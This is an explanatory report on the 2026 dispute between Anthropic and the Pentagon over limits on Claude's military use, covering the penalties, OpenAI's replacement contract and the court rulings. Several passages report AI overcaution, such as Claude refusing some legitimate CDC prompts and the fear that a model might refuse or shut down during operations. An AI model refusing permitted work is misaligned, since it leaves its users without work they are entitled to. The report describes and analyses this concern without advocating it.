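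The Pentagon would have had more trouble with "Independent Oversight". An autonomous weapon built on a language model is not obviously controllable, so an independent body would have to review it before development and could forbid it. The Pentagon might offer its own reviewers. They are independent of industry, and the clause mentions only industry self-regulation, but they are not independent of the Pentagon.

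Tegmark's separate statement on the ultimatum was more direct, rejecting on behalf of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) any use of AI to kill people "without meaningful human control". Unlike any clause of the declaration, that position clearly covers the drone, but it leaves the meaning of control just as open. FLI knew about this problem, having asked in 2024 for an official report giving "concrete guidance for meaningful human control in practice".

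Anthropic would have had a better argument about surveillance. Amodei feared that an agency could build a profile of each person from purchased records. Such a profile consists of "derived inferences", so under "Data Rights and Privacy" people could demand to see and delete it. But they could use that right only if they knew the profile existed. The clause would not stop the agency from buying the records or require it to get a warrant. It also has no exception for criminal investigations, so on a literal reading a suspect could have the police delete the evidence. Congress would almost certainly add exceptions, probably including one for national security, which the Pentagon would then rely on.

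The "Liberty" principles are less useful to Anthropic. None of the declaration's 33 principles contains the word "surveillance", though an unsigned i-SCOOP explainer presents this group as a stand against it. Under these principles, AI "must not curtail" freedom of speech, religious practice or association. A person who stops going to a mosque or a protest for fear of being watched has lost some freedom in practice. The Pentagon would reply that nobody had forbidden that person to go, and a court would have to decide whether fear of being watched is enough to show that AI had curtailed the person's freedom.

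The last part of the dispute was the government's attempt to force a supplier to drop its restrictions. Either side could cite the declaration's clause on this, "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions". Anthropic could describe Hegseth's contract memo and Trump's post as "unilateral" government decrees about AI's role in civic life. The Pentagon could respond that the president, unlike Amodei, was elected, and that a company imposing its own limits on the military is issuing a corporate decree.

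The comparison is not quite even. Anthropic set terms for its own product, and the Pentagon could buy from other companies, whereas an order to every federal agency left Anthropic unable to sell to any part of the federal government. But the clause does not distinguish between a refusal to sell and a government order. It may not apply to the weapons at all, since choosing targets abroad does not obviously transform American work, society or civic life. If it does apply, neither side could decide alone, and the question would go to Congress.

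Nothing in the declaration would protect a company from punishment for refusing a government contract. Most of the principles restrain companies and leave the state to regulate them or judge them in court. The coalition may still have distrusted the state. In the press release, Hardin quoted Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of joining in a "transhumanist project" to replace people and their families. The principles on human control do not specify which humans should be in charge when a company and a government disagree. Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted people to control Claude, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic or the military should set the limits.

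### Criticisms of the text and the drafters' replies

Some of the coalition's members found the text vague. The Project Liberty Institute attached its reservation about the liability and competition clauses when it signed. In May, another signatory, the computer consultancy Donline (2026), posted what appears to be FLI's announcement of its later policy blueprint, *A Better Path*. According to this message, the declaration had left open what meaningful human control requires technically, how liability should apply to AI systems and which institutions could prevent a race to uncontrollable AI.

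In the press release, Aguirre describes the declaration as a "North Star" for a movement. That is a fair answer to part of this criticism, since a statement of direction does not need the detail of a statute. It is a weaker defense of the clauses on criminal penalties and outright bans, because people cannot judge whether they support those without knowing what conduct they cover.

Critics in industry and government think the direction itself is wrong. According to the Agence France-Presse story in Dawn, major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed FLI's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence* contests the word "pro-human" and argues that the most pro-human societies adopted new tools such as printing, electricity and antibiotics, and governed them wisely. The essay apparently comes from the Alliance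 for the Future, a group opposed to heavy AI regulation.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it wants a different kind of AI rather than less AI. In the notes to its podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argues for purpose-built tools under human control. The essay includes antibiotics among its examples, and the declaration uses drug testing as its model for chatbots, so both accept some checks on a useful technology. They disagree about how much a company should have to prove before it builds or sells a system. Neither side has estimated what the declaration would cost. As i-SCOOP points out, large companies can more easily afford expensive testing, so the cost might fall more heavily on smaller ones and could strengthen the monopolies that the coalition opposes.

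Another objection is that focusing on long-term dangers distracts from present ones. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published by the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch before the declaration existed, criticized an approach to AI risk that draws attention to "imagined catastrophes" and away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify. This would be unfair as a criticism of the whole declaration, because the clauses on children, personal data and labeling deal with present harms. It is much fairer as a criticism of the military content. The declaration covers weapons of mass destruction and superintelligence, which does not exist yet, but not the surveillance and conventional weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon were already negotiating about.

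The declaration also creates no agency, fines or inspections, leaving lawsuits and criminal trials as its only means of enforcement. Tegmark told Agence France-Presse, in the version of the story carried by Space War, that this was the first "very clear alternative" with such broad backing. The backing is broad, but the alternative is clear only in outline. Aguirre's essay had already offered more practical measures, including standardized tracking of the computing power that AI developers use. Adding these might have made the declaration much harder for a free-market conservative or a small software company to sign.

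## How the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for refusing its terms

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it could rely only on existing American law. The Pentagon had several legal tools, from cancelling a contract to declaring the company a danger to national security.

### How Claude entered military systems

Claude reached the military mostly inside other companies' products. Palantir, a data-analysis company and a large Pentagon supplier, built it into the Maven Smart System, a platform that sorts and analyzes intelligence. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies. Anthropic trained this version to handle classified material that the commercial one might refuse, according to the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) it filed in its second lawsuit, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The July 2025 agreement,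 worth up to $200 million, was in addition to this work.

For most of this time the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a problem. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force.

The military came to depend on Claude. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was probably talking about classified networks, where Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to install its models.

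### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. When the two sides discussed adding Claude to it in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the "all lawful purposes" term for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors. Amodei and Michael began trading emails and draft clauses on 4 December. On 15 January Amodei set out the limits Anthropic wanted and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

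Michael and Anthropic give different accounts of one offer. Michael later declared in court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, which Anthropic denies ever requesting. But if a commander has to call a company for permission, the company does have a say in that operation, even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession.

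Both sides were blunter in public. Hegseth's January memo on contract language had a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and he said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account by the company's head of policy that the government did not dispute. He then threatened to have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and cut off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency if it did not accept all lawful uses by the deadline. Alternatively, he said, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for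 national defense, to declare Claude essential and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. The government never used the act, so no court had to decide whether it permits this.

When he refused two days later, Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The threats were consistent as bargaining tactics, because both would have hurt the company. But Hegseth needed a finding of fact to carry out either one, and the two findings are hard to reconcile.

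### The penalties from 27 February

Trump's post gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time. Hegseth's post also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Civilian agencies quickly began cutting ties with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Within a week, the Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had cut off access or begun to, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal had issued stop-work orders.

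The Pentagon's written justification, a four-page risk memo by Michael, is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. On 3 March two senior officials recommended designation and Hegseth signed the designation. Anthropic received letters on 4 March notifying it of two designations under different statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memo telling Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The court dates this memo 5 March, while Anthropic gives 6 March.

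On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the models "at nominal cost" during the transition. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked message to his staff, in which he had accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about their new deal.

### What each measure required and whom it reached

The government used five different measures, and they vary greatly in reach.

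| Measure | What the law requires first | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | A decision that ending it serves the government's interest, or a breach by the supplier | The supplier, under that contract |
| President's order to agencies | A power from the Constitution or Congress | Federal agencies |
| Designation under the defense procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Consultation with officials; a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; notice to Congress | The supplier, as contractor or subcontractor, in purchases for national security systems |
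| Designation under FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | A joint recommendation with a risk assessment; notice to the supplier and 30 days to reply; a similar written finding | The supplier, as contractor or subcontractor, in the Pentagon's purchases of covered technology |
| Ban on unrelated business | No statute allows it | Every company that does business with the military |

**Ending a contract** is routine, and an agency can do it "for convenience" without accusing the supplier of anything. It can also decline to sign new contracts. The Pentagon cancelled its $200 million agreement with Anthropic, which has never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. But cancellation could not remove Claude from Maven, because the contract there was with Palantir. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that ordinary procurement powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The difficulty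 was real, but officials had milder options. They could have negotiated a change to Palantir's contract or sought to debar Anthropic, which would have excluded it from most federal subcontracts, but only after notice and a chance to respond.

The president's order bound agencies, not private companies, and required no finding about Anthropic's conduct. The law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) pointed out to government contractors that neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any legal authority in his post.

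**The designation under section 3252** requires a supply chain risk, defined narrowly as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Michael argued that Anthropic met the definition because its restrictions amounted to an "operational veto". This is a strained reading, since Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract and the definition describes covert acts by hostile actors. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters to congressional committees saying that none was available, without discussing any.

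In return for these safeguards, the statute lets the Pentagon act without warning the supplier. It does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies or make contractors drop it from work unrelated to national security systems.

**The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA)** could have broader effects. The law's definition of risk also covers extracting data and "otherwise manipulat[ing]" technology, and a designation can lead an interagency council to consider excluding the supplier from the whole government. Congress wrote the law with Russian and Chinese companies in mind, including Kaspersky and Huawei. As far as Anthropic knows, no official had publicly used section 4713, the part of the law behind this designation, before.

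FASCSA normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to respond before a designation. Hegseth skipped this step under an exception for an "urgent national security interest", which he justified in a single sentence. Anthropic saw that sentence on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with six more months of military use. The Pentagon could answer that an abrupt shutdown in wartime would have been worse than a managed withdrawal. That explains the six months, but not why Anthropic could not have had 30 days to respond in the meantime.

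**The ban on unrelated business** was the most sweeping measure. Read literally, Hegseth's post barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban, but Hegseth did not withdraw it. The Pentagon also has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly giving less work to companies that kept using Claude.

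That possibility worried some business customers. More than 100 contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another model. In its evidence for the lawsuit, where it needed to show serious harm, Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

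### The Pentagon's case

Trump and Hegseth argued mainly that an elected president and the officials he appoints decide how the military fights, and that a company's terms of service should not limit them more than the law does. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that military planning becomes uncertain when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

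Anthropic's refusal was a good reason to buy from someone else, but to treat the company as a potential saboteur, the Pentagon also had to show that the product or the company was dangerous. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

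The technical evidence contradicts most of this. Once a partner installs Claude on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government did not rebut this evidence, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's lawyers had largely dropped the claim of a back door.

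The Pentagon had a better argument about what Anthropic could do before delivering a model. Anthropic shapes a model's behavior in training, so it could in principle build its own moral judgments into the next version. Even without bad intent, training can make a model refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, but a similar refusal during a battle could get people killed. The appeals court in Washington took this danger seriously when it sided with the Pentagon in September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make operations fail.

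But this danger exists with every developer's models, and the "all lawful purposes" term would not have removed it, because a contract does not change what a model has learned to refuse, even if it changes what the Pentagon is allowed to ask. The government's lawyers made a similar point when they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. On that view, Anthropic would have been just as risky if it had accepted the term on 27 February.

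That left trust as the main difference between Anthropic and its competitors. Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the penalties that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic's lawyers replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly and done the damage in secret. This is a strong answer to the charge of sabotage, but it does not address accidental refusals.

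### Anthropic's case

Anthropic based its argument about weapons on the current state of the technology. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracies, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" too. But he thought today's models make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a person, and lack the judgment of trained troops. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, and it had not accepted.

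The Pentagon could reply that it also tests weapons before using them, and that existing policy already requires this. Anthropic knows more than the military about how Claude fails, but less about the weapon, the target and the consequences of not attacking. Even if a weapon passed every military test, Anthropic's restriction would still have barred its use until the company changed its mind. A shared testing standard might have settled this part of the dispute, but neither side seems to have proposed one.

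No test could settle the argument about surveillance, because Amodei's main objection was that the law lets the government buy and combine too much data about Americans. Anthropic also had a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei could hold his position and still agree that Congress should fix the law and that companies should not write their own. He was declining to supply the tool in the meantime, and no particular company is obliged to help the government use a gap in the law.

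Anthropic said in its 27 February statement that, as far as it knew, the two restrictions had not affected any government mission. If so, the Pentagon had little immediate need for the uses it was demanding, and the two sides were fighting over future uses and who would decide on them.

### OpenAI's replacement agreement

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely match Anthropic's. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

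The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than this list. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it does not prevent this use with weapons that have no such requirement.

OpenAI answered that later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing, but none for the "Department policy" that triggers the ban. A court might read the whole clause as referring to policy as it stood in February 2026, or it might apply whatever policy was in force when the dispute arose.

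The original wording on surveillance had a similar weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which might allow monitoring with some constraints, and it tied the ban to existing legal authorities. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through information bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

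The amendment addresses the gap Amodei had described, which makes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic harder to explain. On the day of the announcement, Michael wrote in his risk memo that Anthropic had become more dangerous by insisting on limits "beyond what is in the law". If Amodei is right that the government may legally buy such data, OpenAI's clause also goes beyond the law, and the Pentagon had just accepted it. Alternatively, the clause may add nothing, because it opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws" and the Pentagon might argue that it forbids only surveillance that is already illegal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave the Pentagon room, for instance, to collect data about Americans while searching for foreigners.

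Critics doubted OpenAI's stated limits from the start. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that the contract held to those limits. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* found it perplexing that two of the limits looked identical to the demands that had caused Anthropic's deal to fail.

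OpenAI relied less on the contract's wording than on technical control. It runs the models on cloud servers, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff, and says it can check for itself whether the Pentagon respects the limits. It also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not cover. A drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio would need such a model, but a weapon with a working data link could in principle take orders from a model in the cloud.

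If OpenAI's technical controls work as it describes, they give it more power over military use than Anthropic ever had, because OpenAI can watch for forbidden uses and update its filters while the system is running. Anthropic had a contract term that it could not enforce technically. Michael said he feared a supplier that could interfere with its model during an operation, a concern that applies more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's. Apart from the filters, the only remedy for a breach that OpenAI mentioned was ending the contract.

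### The removal of Claude

In March a federal judge in California suspended most of the government's penalties against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose other companies' models. The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) remained in force.

The Pentagon missed its own deadline. Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models. He said Maven had switched "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report on the BBC's story, 정 (2026) wrote that the original target was the end of August and that the Pentagon missed it by about two months because so many systems contained Claude. But 5 October is only five weeks after the end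 of August, so the delay was at most five weeks.

Officials and contractors described the change as painless. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than both. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael had helped bring about the switch and Sankar's company had to carry out part of it, so neither was likely to admit to problems.

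An unnamed official was less positive, telling Vincent that tasks taking four hours on government systems take 20 minutes at home with Claude, which the official pays for. The official blamed GenAI.mil, complaining that they could not build AI agents on it or use it inside an email inbox, so the comparison shows little about whether the replacement models are worse.

Parts of the government still dealt with Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing Claude. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and talked with the White House about working together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around that time that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. The Korean report on the Pentagon's October announcement does not mention Mythos,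 so it is unclear whether the NSA stopped using it.

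## What the courts decided about the penalties

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because no single court could review all the penalties. A supplier challenging a FASCSA designation must file within 60 days in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The law bars every other court from hearing the challenge. No such rule applied to the penalty under Section 3252 or the posts by Trump and Hegseth, so Anthropic challenged them in an ordinary trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin took the case.

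Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon. The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different statutes, but the courts also interpreted the same events differently.

### Lin's rulings in California

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case is under way. It suspended Trump's instruction, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for an emergency halt to the injunction, which stayed in force through the summer.

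Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered.

Lin mainly found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government argued that there was no speech to protect, only a contract negotiation. Lin replied that contract talks can raise questions of great public concern, as the Supreme Court had held in a case about public-sector unions, and that Amodei had been discussing the limits of government power over AI. To determine the motive, she looked at what officials wrote. In the risk memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and was using the negotiations for its own public relations. Hegseth had also announced the penalty before anyone had done the paperwork, which Lin thought made little sense unless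 the aim was to make a public example of the company.

Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties, the government had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered nothing until it refused the contract term. Lin answered that the two restrictions had also been in force for years, and in that time the Pentagon had praised the company and cleared it for classified work. In her view, negotiators were politely exchanging drafts by email in early 2026 while their superiors punished Anthropic in public. Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, sent the day after Hegseth signed the designation, fits that account well.

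Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it governs. Lin held that a ban across all agencies, combined with a boycott by military contractors, went far beyond what a customer does. She added that the penalties would fail even under the more lenient test, because they were much broader than the supposed danger. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

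Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The government must normally tell a company why it plans to label it a security risk and bar it from federal work, and let it respond before doing so. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the Pentagon's listing of the firm Hesai as a "Chinese military company". She thought an early hearing would have mattered because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude mid-operation, a mistake the company could easily have corrected.

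Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts by adversaries, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job, but did not say that anyone had changed the regulation.

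The record contained little support for the designation. The main document was a memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation. The only earlier supporting document was a contractor's report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described. The government also changed its reasons. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the danger from updated models. Lin concluded that officials had produced reasons for a decision Hegseth had already made.

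Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its argument that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using one company's products, because Anthropic had made the argument only in passing. She therefore didn't decide whether a president could give such an order without a retaliatory motive. Of the 18 federal bodies that Anthropic had sued, she ruled against nine, including the Treasury and the State Department, on the claim that they had cut ties without legal authority. Their lawyers had called the cuts "internal IT housekeeping". Five others, including NASA, had taken only interim steps, and four had taken no part.

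Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, noted that Lin cancelled the designation and issued a separate order of final relief. She considered a permanent injunction necessary because cancelling the designation alone would not stop agencies from acting on Trump's post again. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause because it had been under the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

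None of this obliged the Pentagon to use Claude. It could choose any supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, agreed with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thought she gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier of critical AI. This is a weak criticism of the result, because Lin left the Pentagon free to make any demand and to drop a supplier that refused. The criticism is stronger for subcontractors such as Anthropic. Lin suggested that the Pentagon could have relied on debarment, but the debarment rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, so they might not have covered every use of Claude.

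### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the designation

Lin's injunction protected Anthropic from most of the penalties, but the FASCSA designation stayed in force. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend it until the court had heard the case, and on 8 April the court refused. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges' comparison of the harms. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic, was on the three-judge panel that issued the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

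The court did agree to expedite the case. Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The American Federation of Teachers, whose president had helped draft the Pro-Human AI Declaration, joined a brief from investors and business groups. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon.

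At the argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, pressed Anthropic's lawyer hard on whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all on supply risk. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Two days later the court asked both sides for more briefs. It ruled two to one on 25 September.

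### Katsas's opinion for the majority

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Rao. He quotes FASCSA's definition of a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. The majority held that this definition requires no bad motive. Katsas wrote that Anthropic may act with noble intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The news site Bot Mutiny reports that passage and much of the other reasoning in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

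On this view, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Katsas described how the company trains the model to refuse tasks such as making biological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. He cited Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". He noted that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

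Katsas also relied on the incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about a military operation. According to press reports in the court's record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor was Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The majority thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

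The majority was not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that it has no back door into a model once the Pentagon has installed it. In its view, Anthropic still shapes each new version in training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also concluded that Hegseth did not have to consider milder options for every contractor and use of Claude. He could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of doing so.

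On speech, Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation was a serious penalty. But he found no causal connection between the two, writing that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026 and acted only after the talks failed. Hegseth's post was full of insults, but its substance concerned access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

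The majority held that any mistake the Pentagon made in giving Anthropic notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth denied its request for reconsideration on 3 June. Because Anthropic had made its case and lost, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also rejected its constitutional claim, accepting that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic afterwards.

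### Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that the majority had misread one word. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often take the meaning of a general word from the words around it, and on that approach, she wrote, "manipulate" covers only acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her concluding the opposite, that Anthropic did fit the definition, apparently because its writers left out a "not".)

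She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation, she did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

The majority's best evidence is that Congress wrote "an adversary" in section 3252 and the much wider "any person" in FASCSA eight years later. But that change widens who can pose a risk, and the dispute with Henderson was about what the person must do. On the majority's reading, every AI developer that trains its model to refuse anything "manipulates" it, and so does a software company that disables a feature for some customers. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to call all of them supply chain risks when its main worry was companies like Huawei and Kaspersky. Frazier (2026),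 in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

### Where the two rulings conflict

| Issue | Lin | Katsas | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who poses a risk | An adversary acting covertly | Any person, whatever the motive | Mostly the statutes |
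| Speech | A substantial motive for the penalties | Not a cause of the designation | The same events, read differently |
| Notice | Anthropic had a right to it beforehand | A hearing afterwards was enough | Partly the statutes, partly the Constitution |
| Milder measures | No sign that Hegseth considered any | Hegseth could choose a clean break | Similar wording, applied differently |
| Future models | The Pentagon can test and refuse each one | The Pentagon cannot keep an old one forever | The same facts, weighed differently |

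The clearest difference between the rulings comes from the statutes, which define risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under section 3252, so both courts could be right about their own statute. Lin also reviewed two actions that were not before the D.C. Circuit, Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Both helped persuade her that the government wanted to punish Anthropic.

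However, the judges do disagree about speech, and both argued from timing. Katsas ruled out Anthropic's speech as the reason for the designation because the company had spoken out for years without a penalty, while Lin doubted that the restrictions on Claude were the reason because they had also been in place for years without one. The timing can't show which judge is right, because Anthropic's final refusal and its most prominent criticism came in the same document, Amodei's public statement of 26 February.

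Michael's memo is better evidence, and it shows both motives, since he cited Anthropic's contract terms as well as its hostility in the press. When motives are mixed, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have designated Anthropic anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove the cause, though he didn't consider the question close.

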